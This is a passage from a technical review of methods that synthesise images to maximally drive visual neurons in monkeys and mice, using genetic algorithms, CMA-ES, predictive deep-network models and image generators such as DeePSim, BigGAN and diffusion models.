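Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did both with a method they called XDream. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, favours the ones that score well, and makes new candidates by mixing and altering them. Yamane and colleagues had searched among shaded blobs in a similar way. XDream searches among the images that a generator can make from a latent code of 4,096 numbers. The generator had learned from more than a million photographs, so its images have some of the structure of photographs. (In their 2026 study, Wang and Ponce ran closed-loop searches in V1, V4 and posterior IT with more than one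 generator.)

One run goes as follows:

1. Start with 40 latent codes. Ponce and colleagues chose codes that gave blurry grey textures.
2. Turn each code into an image with the generator.
3. Show each image once while the monkey looks at a small spot. The images were 3 degrees wide and covered the cell's receptive field, and the monkey got a drop of water or juice for every 2 to 7 images it sat through.
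4. Score each code by the spike count, minus the background activity.
5. Copy the ten best codes into the next generation unchanged.
6. Make 30 new codes, each from two parents. One parent supplies three quarters of the numbers and the other supplies the rest.
7. Mutate the new codes. Each number has a one in four chance of changing by a random amount, typically less than 1.
8. Go back to step 2 with the new set of 40.

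If codes had only four numbers, the parents (2, −1, 0, 3) and (1, 4, −2, 0) might produce the child (2, 4, 0, 3), which takes its second number from the second parent. A mutation might then turn it into (2, 4, 0.6, 3). In the real search, about a thousand of each child's 4,096 numbers mutate.

High scores make a code more likely to become a parent, but they don't guarantee it. The algorithm measures how many standard deviations each score lies above the generation's average, halves that figure, and uses it as an exponent of e. A code two standard deviations above average is therefore e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to be chosen as an average one. A mild preference makes sense because the scores are noisy. If all 40 images had a true average of 20 spikes, the highest score would still be about 30 by chance. When an image enters the top ten this way, the monkey sees it again in the next generation,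 and it will probably drop out of the top ten.

### The time budget

Each generation had 40 synthetic images and 40 reference images, which were ordinary pictures that the search did not alter. Each image stayed on the screen for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds, so a generation took 16 to 24 seconds. The maximum of 250 generations took between 67 and 100 minutes and included 20,000 presentations, half of them of synthetic images.

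The actual sessions lasted one to three hours. Dropping the reference images would have halved the minimum time, but the group would then have had little way to tell whether the images had improved or the recording had changed.

### What the neurons produced

Ponce and colleagues ran the loop in seven macaques. Five had permanent 32-electrode arrays in IT. Two of these monkeys had them in posterior IT, two in central IT and one in both. In a sixth monkey, the group inserted a probe into central IT on each recording day. The seventh had an array in V1.

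The group carried out 46 experiments in IT, recording from either one cell or several at each site. Responses to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 experiments, with average gains ranging from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. The strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference image in 25 experiments, and was higher in 24 of those. The difference was not significant in the other 21, so the method was much more reliable at improving its own images than at surpassing photographs.

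One of the cells was the posterior IT neuron described earlier, which had responded most to photographs of monkeys. At first it fired less to the grey textures than to the reference images. A curve fitted to its responses then rose by 51.5 spikes per second for the synthetic images and fell by 15.5 for the reference images. The group repeated the search on other days, and all three runs ended with a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller round pink or brown region with several dark spots. The final image combined features that occur together in the monkey photographs, although it did not show a monkey, so the search alone did not show which of those features the cell needed.

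Other sites produced simpler pictures. One in monkey Jo produced a small black square, and one in monkey Ge repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background. A site in monkey Y1, in a region that responded more strongly to pictures of places, produced straight-edged shapes. Some images looked like faces or bodies, while others had no obvious subject. In his thesis *Seeing Context*, Xiao (2023) concluded that IT neurons respond just as strongly to features that are hard to put into words as to recognisable categories.

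At one site in monkey Ge, the strongest responses were to photographs of the animals' daily caretaker in a mask and gown. The photographs evoked only four more spikes per second than the synthetic images did, and the evolved image somewhat resembled the photographs.

An evolved image should also help predict how the cell responds to pictures not used in the search. To test this, Ponce and colleagues compared each evolved image with a large collection of photographs (about 60,000 in one set and 100,300 in another), measuring similarity by the activations in a late layer of AlexNet. They picked the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar, and showed them to the same site in the same session. They did this three or four times in each of three monkeys. The most similar photographs evoked the strongest responses, and the typical drop from one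 group to the next was between 5.7 and 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The evolved images evoked more spikes than any of the three groups.

This is good evidence that the evolved images reflect the cell's wider preferences and aren't oddities that happen to excite it. The test is coarse, though, because it compares only three widely separated groups. Ponce and colleagues also point out that the result does not show that this AlexNet layer is the best description of what IT cells respond to.

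In V1, the group could check the evolved images against a direct measurement, because gratings can show a cell's preferred orientation. In six runs at four sites, the group measured how strongly each orientation appeared in the part of the evolved image inside the receptive field. These strengths correlated with the cell's responses to gratings at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data, even though the search's only information about orientation came from spike counts.

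### Tests on artificial units

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested how good evolved images are by comparing them with the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet. Nobody can show a monkey that many photographs, so they used units in artificial networks, which they treated as black boxes by ignoring the weights. Each search had 10,000 presentations.

For CaffeNet's "goldfish" unit, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, the best in all of ImageNet gave 40.55, and the evolved image gave 72.42. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers in seven networks. In every layer tested except the early layers of two Inception-family networks, the evolved images typically gave higher activations than the best ImageNet photograph.

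They then made the units noisy by drawing each response from a Poisson distribution, with a good photograph producing about 20 spikes. The search still beat 10,000 random photographs in four of the five layers tested, and in two middle and late layers of CaffeNet it still beat all of ImageNet. It did worst on CaffeNet's output layer. Even when a good photograph produced only 5 spikes, the search beat ImageNet for around half of the units in every layer tested except the deepest.

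The choice of random starting images made little difference to the final activations, which varied by less than 10% across ten starts, although the final pictures differed in detail. Xiao and Kreiman also started from the 20 ImageNet photographs that activated each unit most, the 20 that activated it least, and 20 from the middle. This had no clear effect in an early layer, but in the output layer each step up from worst to middle to best raised the final activation by 0.06 or 0.35 of the best photograph's activation, depending on how they converted the photographs into codes. The searches that started lower had therefore probably not reached the maximum, so 10,000 presentations may be too few for the most selective units.

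### The genetic algorithm and CMA-ES

Other searches can also work from scores. Xiao and Kreiman estimated the gradient from small changes to the code, which gave better results than the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers when there was no noise. With noise, this method did worse than the genetic algorithm in every layer and often failed to find a good image.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, found a stronger rival. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, does not breed individual codes. It keeps one central code m and draws each new generation from a cloud of random codes around it:

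z ~ N(m, σ²C)

Here σ sets the size of the cloud and the covariance matrix C sets its shape. After each generation, the algorithm moves m towards a weighted average of the best codes and adjusts σ according to how far m has moved recently. It is also supposed to stretch the cloud along directions that have led to stronger responses.

With 3,000 presentations per search, CMA-ES reached 1.96 times the activation of the genetic algorithm on noiseless AlexNet units and 1.46 times at the highest noise level. Wang and Ponce then compared the two in two monkeys with electrodes in V1, V4 and IT, using a faster variant of CMA-ES called CholeskyCMA. They mixed the images from both searches in the same session, so that any change in the recording would affect both. Neither search raised the response in 2 of the 14 experiments. In the other 12, the final response was on average 44% higher with CMA-ES.

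The comparison may somewhat favour CMA-ES, because Wang and Ponce tuned its settings but took those of the genetic algorithm from the 2019 experiments, where Ponce and colleagues had not optimised them extensively. However, Xiao and Kreiman had found that the genetic algorithm performed about equally well over a wide range of settings, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Surprisingly, adapting the covariance matrix C, the step that gives CMA-ES its name, contributed almost nothing. For codes of 4,096 numbers, C has about 8.4 million separate entries, and a search provides only 3,000 scores for estimating them, so the standard algorithm changes C extremely slowly. At the end of the CholeskyCMA searches, the cloud was still almost a sphere, with a variance in its widest direction only 1.0002 times that in its narrowest.

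Wang and Ponce attributed much of the success to steps that change the pattern less as the search proceeds. Over the search, m gets longer. With this generator, the length of a code mainly affects the contrast of the image, while its direction determines the pattern. A step of the same size turns a long code through a smaller angle than a short one, so the pattern changes less. The typical angle between codes in the same generation fell from 90 degrees to about 29, so the images were very different at the start and small variations on one image by the end.

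SphereCMA was built to test this explanation. It fixes the length of the codes, leaves out C and reduces the angle on a schedule. It beat CholeskyCMA by about 7% overall, which supports the explanation. But the advantage appeared only in units without noise, so there is little reason to expect an improvement in monkeys.

### How a run fails

An electrode can shift, and the signal from one cell can grow, fade or be replaced by a neighbour's. Responses to the reference images help detect these changes. If responses to both the reference and synthetic images rise from 20 to 40 spikes per second, the recording has probably changed. If responses to the references stay near 20 while those to the synthetic images reach 60, the synthetic images have improved. In the IT experiments of Ponce and colleagues, the average change for the references ranged from −11 to 9 spikes per second across animals,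 well below the gains for the synthetic images. They also excluded between 15 and 35 generations from the analysis of each of three experiments because the isolation of the cell or the threshold for counting a spike had changed.

Slow drift does less harm to the search itself, because the algorithm compares only images from the same generation, which are shown within about half a minute of each other. The danger is that the recording switches to a different cell, because the search then starts to favour images that the new cell prefers.

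Neurons also adapt, responding less to images shown repeatedly. Ponce and colleagues attributed the small declines in the reference responses to adaptation. These declines may underestimate adaptation to the synthetic images, because the synthetic images in late generations look much alike, while the reference images differ from one another. A response curve that levels off may therefore reflect adaptation as well as a search that has reached its peak.

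A run can also fail at the start if none of the first 40 images affects the cell, because the scores then contain only noise and the algorithm picks parents at random. The average response stays flat in such runs, and Wang and Ponce stopped them. The images are a poor guide to whether a run is working, because they change even when parents are picked at random. When Wang and Ponce ran CMA-ES on pure noise, the central code still followed a smooth path, much like the path in a successful run. The code's length also tends to grow as the random steps add up, which raises the contrast of the images. Since neurons usually respond more to higher contrast, a small rise in firing early in a run doesn't prove that the search has found a pattern the cell prefers.

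A search that stops at a local peak is harder to recognise, because its response curve looks like that of a successful search. Experimenters can repeat the run from different starting images and compare the results. Xiao and Kreiman did this with artificial units and then blended the codes of two evolved images. In the deeper layers, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original, which suggests separate peaks or a curved ridge between them. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) reports that responses in monkeys fall away smoothly around evolved images. A nearby peak should therefore be easy to climb, but there could still be a higher one elsewhere.

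Many electrodes pick up several cells at once, so the search maximises their combined spike count. Suppose one cell fires 30 spikes to a stripe and 2 to a dot, and its neighbour does the reverse. Each picture then gives a total of 32. If a picture containing both draws 20 spikes from each cell, the total is 40, and the search will select it even though each cell fires more to the stripe or the dot alone. Sorting spikes by their shape can separate the cells, but not always.

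Mixing the responses of neighbouring cells is less of a problem where those cells have similar preferences. Ponce and colleagues deliberately ran searches on the average response of a whole array in three monkeys, and the response rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites. Even in the monkey with the lowest figure, the images contained shapes like those from searches on single sites.

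## Optimising images through a model trained on recorded neurons

Optimising an image directly on a living neuron takes a long recording session for that one cell. Researchers can instead record many neurons while the animal looks at ordinary photographs, train a network to predict each neuron's response, and run the search on the network. The network's weights are available, so the search can use gradient ascent, and extra steps don't require more time with the animal. Researchers then show the animal only the finished image and record the real neuron's response.

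Walker, Sinz and Tolias introduced this procedure as the "inception loop" in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). A neuron's most exciting image, or MEI, is the image that the model predicts will drive that neuron most at a fixed contrast.

### Three steps over several days

Walker and colleagues used a two-photon microscope to record more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice. The mice's excitatory neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires. The microscope measured this glow only about eight times a second, so a "response" here is a cell's estimated activity over half a second, not a count of spikes.

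On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 greyscale photographs once and another 100 ten times each. Each photograph appeared for half a second, followed by a grey screen for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the 6,000 presentations took about an hour and a half. Overnight, the group trained networks on the responses and made MEIs for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the following days, they showed each mouse the MEIs made for its own neurons.

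The last step requires finding the same cells again under the microscope. The group took a three-dimensional picture of the tissue before each session and matched cells by position. They then checked the matches by comparing how the paired cells responded to repeated photographs.

### The parts of the model

Five thousand noisy responses are far too few to train a deep network for one neuron. The model therefore uses the same core of three convolutional layers for all the neurons. The core computes a set of features at every position in the photograph and is trained on the responses of thousands of neurons.

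Each neuron has its own readout, which picks one position in the image and combines the features there:

r = g(w · v + b)

Here v is the list of features at that position, w is the neuron's list of weights, b is a constant, and g is a function that keeps the response positive. Suppose the core gives three features the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the neuron's weights are 1, 2 and −1, and b is 0. The weighted sum is 1.8, and g adds 1 to any positive sum, so the predicted response is 2.8. Training sets the weights and the position, which corresponds to the centre of the neuron's receptive field.

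Two further parts of the model correct for what the mouse is doing. Monkeys can learn to keep their eyes on a spot, but training mice to do this is impractical. A small network called the shifter therefore converts pupil position into a single shift, which is applied to every neuron's readout position. Another network, the modulator, calculates a gain for each neuron from pupil size, its rate of change and the mouse's running speed. A gain of 1.5 raises the response of 2.8 to 4.2.

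For each photograph, training reduces r̂ − r log r̂, where r is the recorded response and r̂ is the predicted one. If r is 4, the value is −0.77 for a prediction of 2, −1.55 for a prediction of 4 and −0.32 for a prediction of 8, so the correct prediction has the lowest value. Walker and colleagues kept 523 of the 5,000 photographs out of the training set and stopped training when predictions for those photographs no longer improved. Longer training might only have fitted the noise.

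### Measuring accuracy when the neuron is noisy

Because responses are noisy, even a perfect model can't predict every one, so researchers compare a model with the best that the noise allows. If CC is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, and CC_max is an estimate of the correlation that a perfect model would reach, the normalised correlation is

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

For example, suppose a neuron's average response varies from image to image with a variance of 4, and noise adds a variance of 12. A model that predicts the averages exactly has a correlation of √(4/16) = 0.5 with single responses, so a model with a correlation of 0.4 scores 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

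Walker and colleagues used a slightly different ceiling, which they called the oracle. For each photograph that a mouse saw ten times, they used the average of nine responses to predict the tenth. That average still contains some noise. In the example, its correlation with a single response is only 0.43, so the same model would score 0.92 relative to the oracle and a perfect model would score 1.15. Their network reached 77.8% of the oracle across all neurons. This is a good result, but the figure is somewhat inflated and not directly comparable with normalised correlations from other work.

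A model that predicts a neuron's responses to photographs well may still be wrong about an optimised image. Gradient ascent moves it away from the training images and favours patterns whose effect the model overestimates, so it is essential to test the result on the real neuron.

### Corners and checkerboards in mouse V1

The textbook stimulus for a V1 cell is a Gabor patch, a striped grating that fades out towards its edges. Many of the MEIs looked quite different, with sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes or irregular dotted textures. For a given neuron, searches that started from different noise images led to the same shape, so they did not seem to get stuck at local peaks for these cells.

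For comparison, the group trained a second network with the same core but without its nonlinear steps. The best images for this linear network, which are pictures of its weights, lacked the fine detail of the MEIs, and some did resemble Gabor patches.

The group also used the full model to choose two other kinds of control. One was the best Gabor patch from a large grid of positions, sizes, angles, stripe widths and phases. The other was the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped with a soft mask to the area that mattered in the MEI. They matched the average brightness and contrast of these images to those of the MEIs, and in a separate session they tested the uncropped photographs too. The counts below are of neurons:

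| Control | Tested | Stronger response to MEI | Significantly stronger to MEI | Significantly stronger to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network's image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The first row covers all five mice, but the other three rows come from a single mouse. The optimised images have a large advantage over Gabor patches and a smaller one over cropped photographs, since the difference from photographs was not significant in either direction for 87 of the 150 neurons.

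Some of the choices in the experiment favoured the MEIs. Walker and colleagues first kept the cells that both networks predicted well, 206 to 346 in each mouse, and then took the 150 for which the full network had the largest advantage over the linear one. A Gabor-like description was most likely to fail for these cells, so 93 out of 150 is not an estimate for V1 as a whole. The Gabor patches all had circular outlines, and an elongated patch might have done better for some neurons. The model that made the MEIs was also used to choose the images they were compared with, so the mice were never shown photographs that it underrated.

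Still, the model predicted responses well for images unlike its training set. Each neuron was tested with all 150 MEIs made for its mouse, and the correlation between predicted and recorded responses averaged 0.68.

The photographs also showed that corners and curved strokes like those in the MEIs occur in natural scenes, but they are rare. The best of only 5,000 cropped photographs looked strikingly like the MEIs. By the model's estimate, however, an average of 1.6% of the photographs reached half the activation of the MEI, and only 0.04%, or two in 5,000, reached three quarters of it.

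When the group used the MEIs as linear filters, the MEIs predicted the neurons' responses to photographs less well than the linear network's images did. An MEI should therefore not be treated as a template that the neuron compares with each incoming image. It marks a peak in the neuron's response, and a nonlinear neuron's response can fall away from that peak in ways the image does not show.

### Why several models are better than one

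Walker and colleagues trained each network four times, starting from different random weights, and averaged the four gradients at every step of the search. Suppose the four networks predict responses of 10, 9, 10 and 11 to one image, and 22, 5, 4 and 5 to another. A search on the first network alone would select the second image, but a search on all four would select the first, because its average predicted response is 10 and the second image's is 9.

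The same reasoning applies to the gradients at each step. If the errors in the four gradients are independent, averaging halves the typical error and preserves what the gradients have in common. Much of the high-frequency noise in optimised images depends on the particular network and the starting image, and the group found that averaging reduced it. They also blurred the image after each step and weakened the high-frequency components of the gradient, as in feature visualisation.

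Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and four copies of one architecture trained on the same responses may well share some. DeepTune, a framework for V4 neurons that Abbasi-Asl and colleagues described in 2018, pools models built on different image-recognition networks and keeps the patterns stable across them. Agreement between models that differ in design is stronger evidence than agreement between near-copies. But if the training photographs contained almost no red, for example, every model would have to extrapolate the neuron's response to red, and their predictions might all be wrong in the same way.

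### Controlling sites in monkey V4

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) applied this approach to macaque V4 and asked whether a model of the visual system is good enough to control it. They started from deep networks that were already the most accurate models of the primate object-recognition pathway, and used them to synthesise images for particular recording sites.

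In one task, the synthetic images predictably drove a chosen site beyond the highest activity that natural images produced. This is a demanding test because the model must correctly predict responses stronger than any in its training data. But a site can mix the spikes of several cells, so a separate test on single V4 neurons was needed to show that the result holds for them too.

The other task was to drive one site while suppressing the others, which requires a different objective for the search. One suitable score is e^(r_t) divided by the sum of e^(r_i) over all sites, where r_t is the response of the target site. With responses of 3 at the target and 2 at each of two neighbours, the score is 0.58. An image that raises the target to 4 and both neighbours to 3.5 lowers the score to 0.45. An image that reduces the target to 2.5 but the neighbours to 0.5 raises it to 0.79. The same formula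 is used for class probabilities, but here suppressing the other sites is part of the aim, and the highest-scoring image may leave the target site's response well below its peak.

Bashivan and colleagues reported an unprecedented degree of independent control over populations of V4 sites, though they described the method as "not yet perfect". Some shortfall is almost inevitable, because if two sites prefer nearly the same pattern, no image will drive one and silence the other, however good the model is. Suppressing a dozen neighbouring sites also requires the model to predict all their responses to the same image accurately, whereas the first task requires an accurate prediction for only one site.

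### When the animal's state changes the best image

In Walker and colleagues' model, running and pupil size only scale the responses to all images by the same factor, so they can't change which image is best. In *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity* (2022), Franke, Willeke and colleagues instead fed pupil size, its rate of change and running speed into the network along with the image. They could then fix these values, search for the MEI, and repeat the search for a different state.

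They used colour images, which a projector displayed in ultraviolet and green light. Mice have cones sensitive to each, and green-sensitive rods that work in dimmer light. The group compared a quiet state (no running, very small pupil) with an active state (running, large pupil). In the quiet state, nearly all the V1 neurons had MEIs with more contrast in green. In the active state, the MEIs shifted towards ultraviolet, and the MEIs of neurons in the back part of V1, which receives signals from the upper half of the visual field, became mainly ultraviolet. The spatial pattern of the MEIs hardly changed.

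The shift was fast. In four of the six mice, it already appeared in models trained on active trials from just the first second after the change of state.

To check the MEIs, the group showed 150 of them to the neurons the next day, and more than 65% of the neurons responded most strongly to their own MEI. The group tested the colour shift separately by flashing simple patterns of spots and averaging the ones that preceded each neuron's activity, a method that needs no deep network. This test confirmed the shift in the back and middle of V1. At the front, the shift appeared only when the group compared more extreme pupil sizes.

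Franke and colleagues used eye drops to show that wider pupils cause the shift towards ultraviolet. When they widened the pupils of quiet mice with atropine, the preferred colours shifted towards ultraviolet. When they narrowed the pupils with carbachol, running still raised the neurons' activity but no longer produced the shift. They also held the pupil wide open and dimmed the screen about thirtyfold, which moved the preferences back towards green. An active mouse's pupil can have up to ten times the area of a quiet one's, and the extra light is probably enough to switch vision from rods to cones.

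The colour in these MEIs therefore depends on the eye as well as on the V1 neuron's connections. A model trained without regard to pupil size would blend the two states and might give a colour that is not the best for either state.

### One core for many mice

Walker and colleagues trained a new model for each mouse. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) instead trained one core on data from eight mice. The data were more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. For a new mouse, they kept this core fixed and fitted only the readouts and the corrections for viewpoint and behaviour. Because the stimuli are videos, the core also has a form of memory that lets earlier frames affect the predicted response.

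Using the shared core reduces how much recording is needed from a new mouse. Models trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes of video for the median normalised correlation to pass 0.65 in all four new mice, while models with the shared core needed less than 30.

The models also predicted responses to types of stimuli that no part of them had been trained on, including still photographs, drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. Models with the shared core reached a median above 0.55 for the Gabor patches after training on 16 minutes of natural video. Models trained from scratch needed over an hour of video to match this.

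The result matters for optimised images because they too lie outside the training data. But a normalised correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30% of the explainable variance, and success with dots and gratings does not show that the model is accurate for the unusual patterns a search may find. Wang and colleagues attributed most of their gain in accuracy to the amount of data. Removing the correction for viewpoint lowered accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the one for behaviour lowered it by 2.8%.

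They also applied the shared core to MICrONS, a project that recorded a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the individual connections in the same tissue. The 14 recordings averaged only 42 minutes of training data, and the core raised their median normalised correlations from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can keep running searches on these model neurons indefinitely. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) uses sets of varied exciting images for each model neuron to analyse its invariance. However, the anatomical work destroyed the tissue, so researchers can't show new images to the original cells and have to test them in other mice.

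### The model or the cell?

The two methods differ most in how many neurons they can handle at once. A full run of 250 generations in the experiments of Ponce and colleagues took at least 67 minutes for one target, so 150 neurons would take about 168 hours. Even a search of 3,000 presentations, the length Wang and Ponce used on artificial units, would take 10 to 15 minutes per neuron at the same pace, or 25 to 38 hours in all. Walker and colleagues recorded the training data for all 150 neurons in an hour and a half. A session comparing their MEIs with the linear network's images had 7,000 presentations and took about an hour and three quarters. These comparisons are rough, since one group recorded spikes in monkeys and the other a slower signal in mice.

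A model also lets researchers ask new questions about the same neuron. They can restart the search from hundreds of noise images, change the contrast limit or, as in the work on colour, change the animal's state in the model. In direct evolution, each of these changes requires another recording session, and the electrode may no longer be next to the same cell.

Direct evolution, by contrast, doesn't require predicting the neuron's responses. Every image that survives to the next generation has produced spikes in the cell itself. The method works for any neuron that responds measurably to some of the starting images, including neurons that no current model predicts well, which inception loops usually leave out. Walker and colleagues considered only cells in the more reliable half of their recordings, and then only those among the best-predicted 30% for each network, so a collection of MEIs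 over-represents neurons that the model predicts well.

Testing the MEI on the real cell can reveal some of the model's errors but not others. If the model badly overestimates the response to an image, the cell's weak response makes the error clear. But if the model has missed a better image, the cell may still respond strongly to the MEI, and more than to any control, so the results won't show that a better image exists. Walker and colleagues completed their loop only once and proposed further rounds with images close to the MEI. Those rounds could correct small errors near the peak, but finding a quite different and better image would require searching further away, perhaps by evolving images directly on the same cell, starting from random ones.

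## Choosing the image generator, and how the choice shapes the result

Many different images can drive a neuron about equally hard, and the image prior largely determines which ones a search finds. Suppose a neuron fires 50 spikes per second to any picture with a dark curve in the upper left, whatever fills the rest. A search that adjusts each pixel independently might produce the curve surrounded by noise. A generator trained on animals might produce a dog whose back forms the curve, and a program that renders solid shapes might produce a shaded bump. All three images would drive the neuron at the same rate, but someone who saw only the dog would probably describe the neuron wrongly.

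With a generator G, the search looks for the code z that maximises the neuron's response, f(G(z)). It can't find an image that no code produces. It also rarely finds an image that it can reach only through images the neuron barely responds to. An experimenter usually can't tell from a single run which of these reasons explains why an image didn't appear.

### Free pixels

A search over free pixels can produce any image within the contrast limit, including noise. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes models of voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that an MRI scanner measures. It argues for free pixels because images made under naturalistic constraints may not be faithful to the model. Without those constraints, however, some features are hard to recognise.

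That argument is good when the aim is to examine a model, including its mistakes, but weaker when the aim is to learn about a cell, because an image that exploits an error in the model may have no effect on the cell.

### DeePSim

The first XDream experiments used a generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), who trained networks to turn the activity of a layer in AlexNet back into a picture. The DeePSim fc6 version starts from a layer of 4,096 units, each receiving input from the whole image.

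The generator receives the layer's activity for each training photograph and produces a picture from it. Nguyen and colleagues summarise three conditions the picture must meet. It must match the photograph pixel by pixel, produce similar activity in the middle of a comparison network, and be mistaken for a photograph by a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell photographs from generated pictures.

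Training the generator only to match pixels would favour blurry images. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 or 1, guessing 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while guessing 0 or 1 gives 0.5. The other two conditions push the generator towards sharp images.

The image also depends on which layer the codes come from. Nguyen and colleagues found that codes from earlier, convolutional layers produced the same fragment repeatedly, while codes from fc6 produced a coherent layout. They suspected that this was because each number in an early layer describes one small patch, so the search has to adjust the patches separately, without information about the whole.

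Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pictures reflected the units or only the prior. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. To alter the photographs, they shuffled the quarters of each image for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the others. DeePSim can therefore produce images quite unlike the photographs it learned from when a unit responds best to such images.

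This was a judgement by eye. The generator did not produce faces of people or animals well, and its pictures got worse the more the target network's design differed from CaffeNet's.

According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), the generator is this flexible because codes that never occurred in training can produce pictures that resemble no particular object. The generator can also combine contours, spots, colours and textures in an enormous number of ways, and many of the results look like objects or parts of objects. This range is useful when nobody knows what a cell prefers. But most DeePSim images contain no whole object, so a cell that needs a whole object to respond may never be shown one.

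### BigGAN

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from photographs. It was built to produce sharp, centred objects from the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its input code has only 256 numbers. Half set the category, and the other half vary things like pose and size within it. A search can also end at a code between two categories.

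Wang and Ponce found in their 2026 study that BigGAN's images were much closer to ImageNet photographs than DeePSim's, with a Fréchet inception distance of 10 against 197. But DeePSim was much better at reproducing a given image. When Wang and Ponce adjusted each generator's code to match 101 random photographs, the median correlation between copy and original was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN's copies often had the right overall colour but a single, vaguely human figure in the middle.

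A better BigGAN code may exist even when the copy is poor, since the search may have got stuck. But that code is likely to be at least as hard to find when the search is guided only by noisy spike counts.

### Diffusion models

*Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues, 2023) uses a predictive model of a neuron to steer a diffusion model. Each denoising step combines the diffusion model's estimate of the noise with the gradient of the predicted response, so the image becomes cleaner while the model neuron's predicted response increases.

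The predictive model learned from clean photographs, so its predictions for a half-noisy image would mean little. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues therefore feed it an estimate of the finished picture:

x̂ = (x − √(1 − a) · ε) / √a

Here x is the current image, ε is the estimated noise, and a runs from near 0 (almost all noise) to 1 (no noise). For example, if a is 0.64, a pixel with value 0.7 and estimated noise 0.5 has an estimated clean value of (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.5. No one has to show noisy pictures to an animal or retrain the diffusion model.

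They tested the method on 90 model neurons from macaque V4, with two designs of predictive model. One reads each neuron's features from a fixed position, and the other, the "attention" model, can shift the position from image to image. They made every image with one set of five networks and scored it on a separate set. The figures are average predicted responses:

| Images made with | Scored on | Pixel gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
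|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | Fixed position | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Fixed position | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | Fixed position | 4.42 | 5.50 |

All the differences except the first were statistically significant. Restricting the search to natural-looking images raised the response, probably because a free pixel search fits quirks of the networks that guide it, and the separate networks used for scoring don't share all of those quirks. MACO's natural-looking images had lower activations than less restricted ones, but in that case the same network made and scored the images. Diffusion was also faster, at 46 seconds per image against 219.

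A single number sets how strongly the neuron's gradient counts. Low values give natural-looking scenes, and higher ones give stronger predicted responses.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tested the new images only on models, so a real V4 cell might not respond as predicted. They also acknowledge a warning from earlier work that priors can hide a model's biases. Researchers who see pixel noise can suspect that something may be wrong with the model, but they get no such warning from a plausible patch of fur. The prior also fills in colour. The diffusion model produces colour pictures, but the method averages their colour channels before passing them to the predictive model, so the hues must come from the diffusion model.

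### Shapes in three dimensions

*Beyond Pixels* (Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues, 2025) optimises a three-dimensional shape instead of an image. The method starts from a sheet or sphere made of small triangles. A differentiable renderer turns the shape into a picture and passes gradients back to the shape. The search uses these gradients to move the corners of the triangles and raise a model V4 neuron's response. Penalties keep the surface smooth and stop the triangles from collapsing.

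The lighting, camera and grey background stay fixed during the search, and the shape has no texture or colour of its own. Predicted responses to these shapes were lower than to diffusion images, which Elumalai and colleagues attribute to the missing texture. They also picked neurons whose earlier optimised images looked like geometric shapes, so the results don't show how well the method would work for V4 in general.

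After the search has finished, a researcher can rotate the shape or move the lamp without changing anything else, which is very hard to do by editing pixels. One model neuron kept responding through moderate rotations but needed light from near the front, towards the upper right. The curved outline was visible under almost every lamp position, so the outline alone was not enough to drive the model neuron. Yamane and colleagues also used shaded solids, but this method's renderer can replace many rounds of trial shapes with a gradient-based search. However, the method needs a model of the neuron, and no one has yet shown these shapes to the real cells.

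### Two generators, one site

Wang and Ponce compared DeePSim and BigGAN directly on living neurons. In each session they chose one site in V1, V4 or posterior IT (PIT) of a macaque and ran a search with each generator. Both searches used CMA-ES, and the monkey saw images from both mixed together. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the score was the site's firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared.

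They kept 154 of 170 paired runs, 90 from one monkey and 64 from another, and dropped the unstable or short ones. The runs came from 87 electrode positions, some of them tested several times, and most of the signals mixed several cells. A search counted as successful if two consecutive generations drew significantly more spikes than the first two:

| Area | Paired runs | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
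|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

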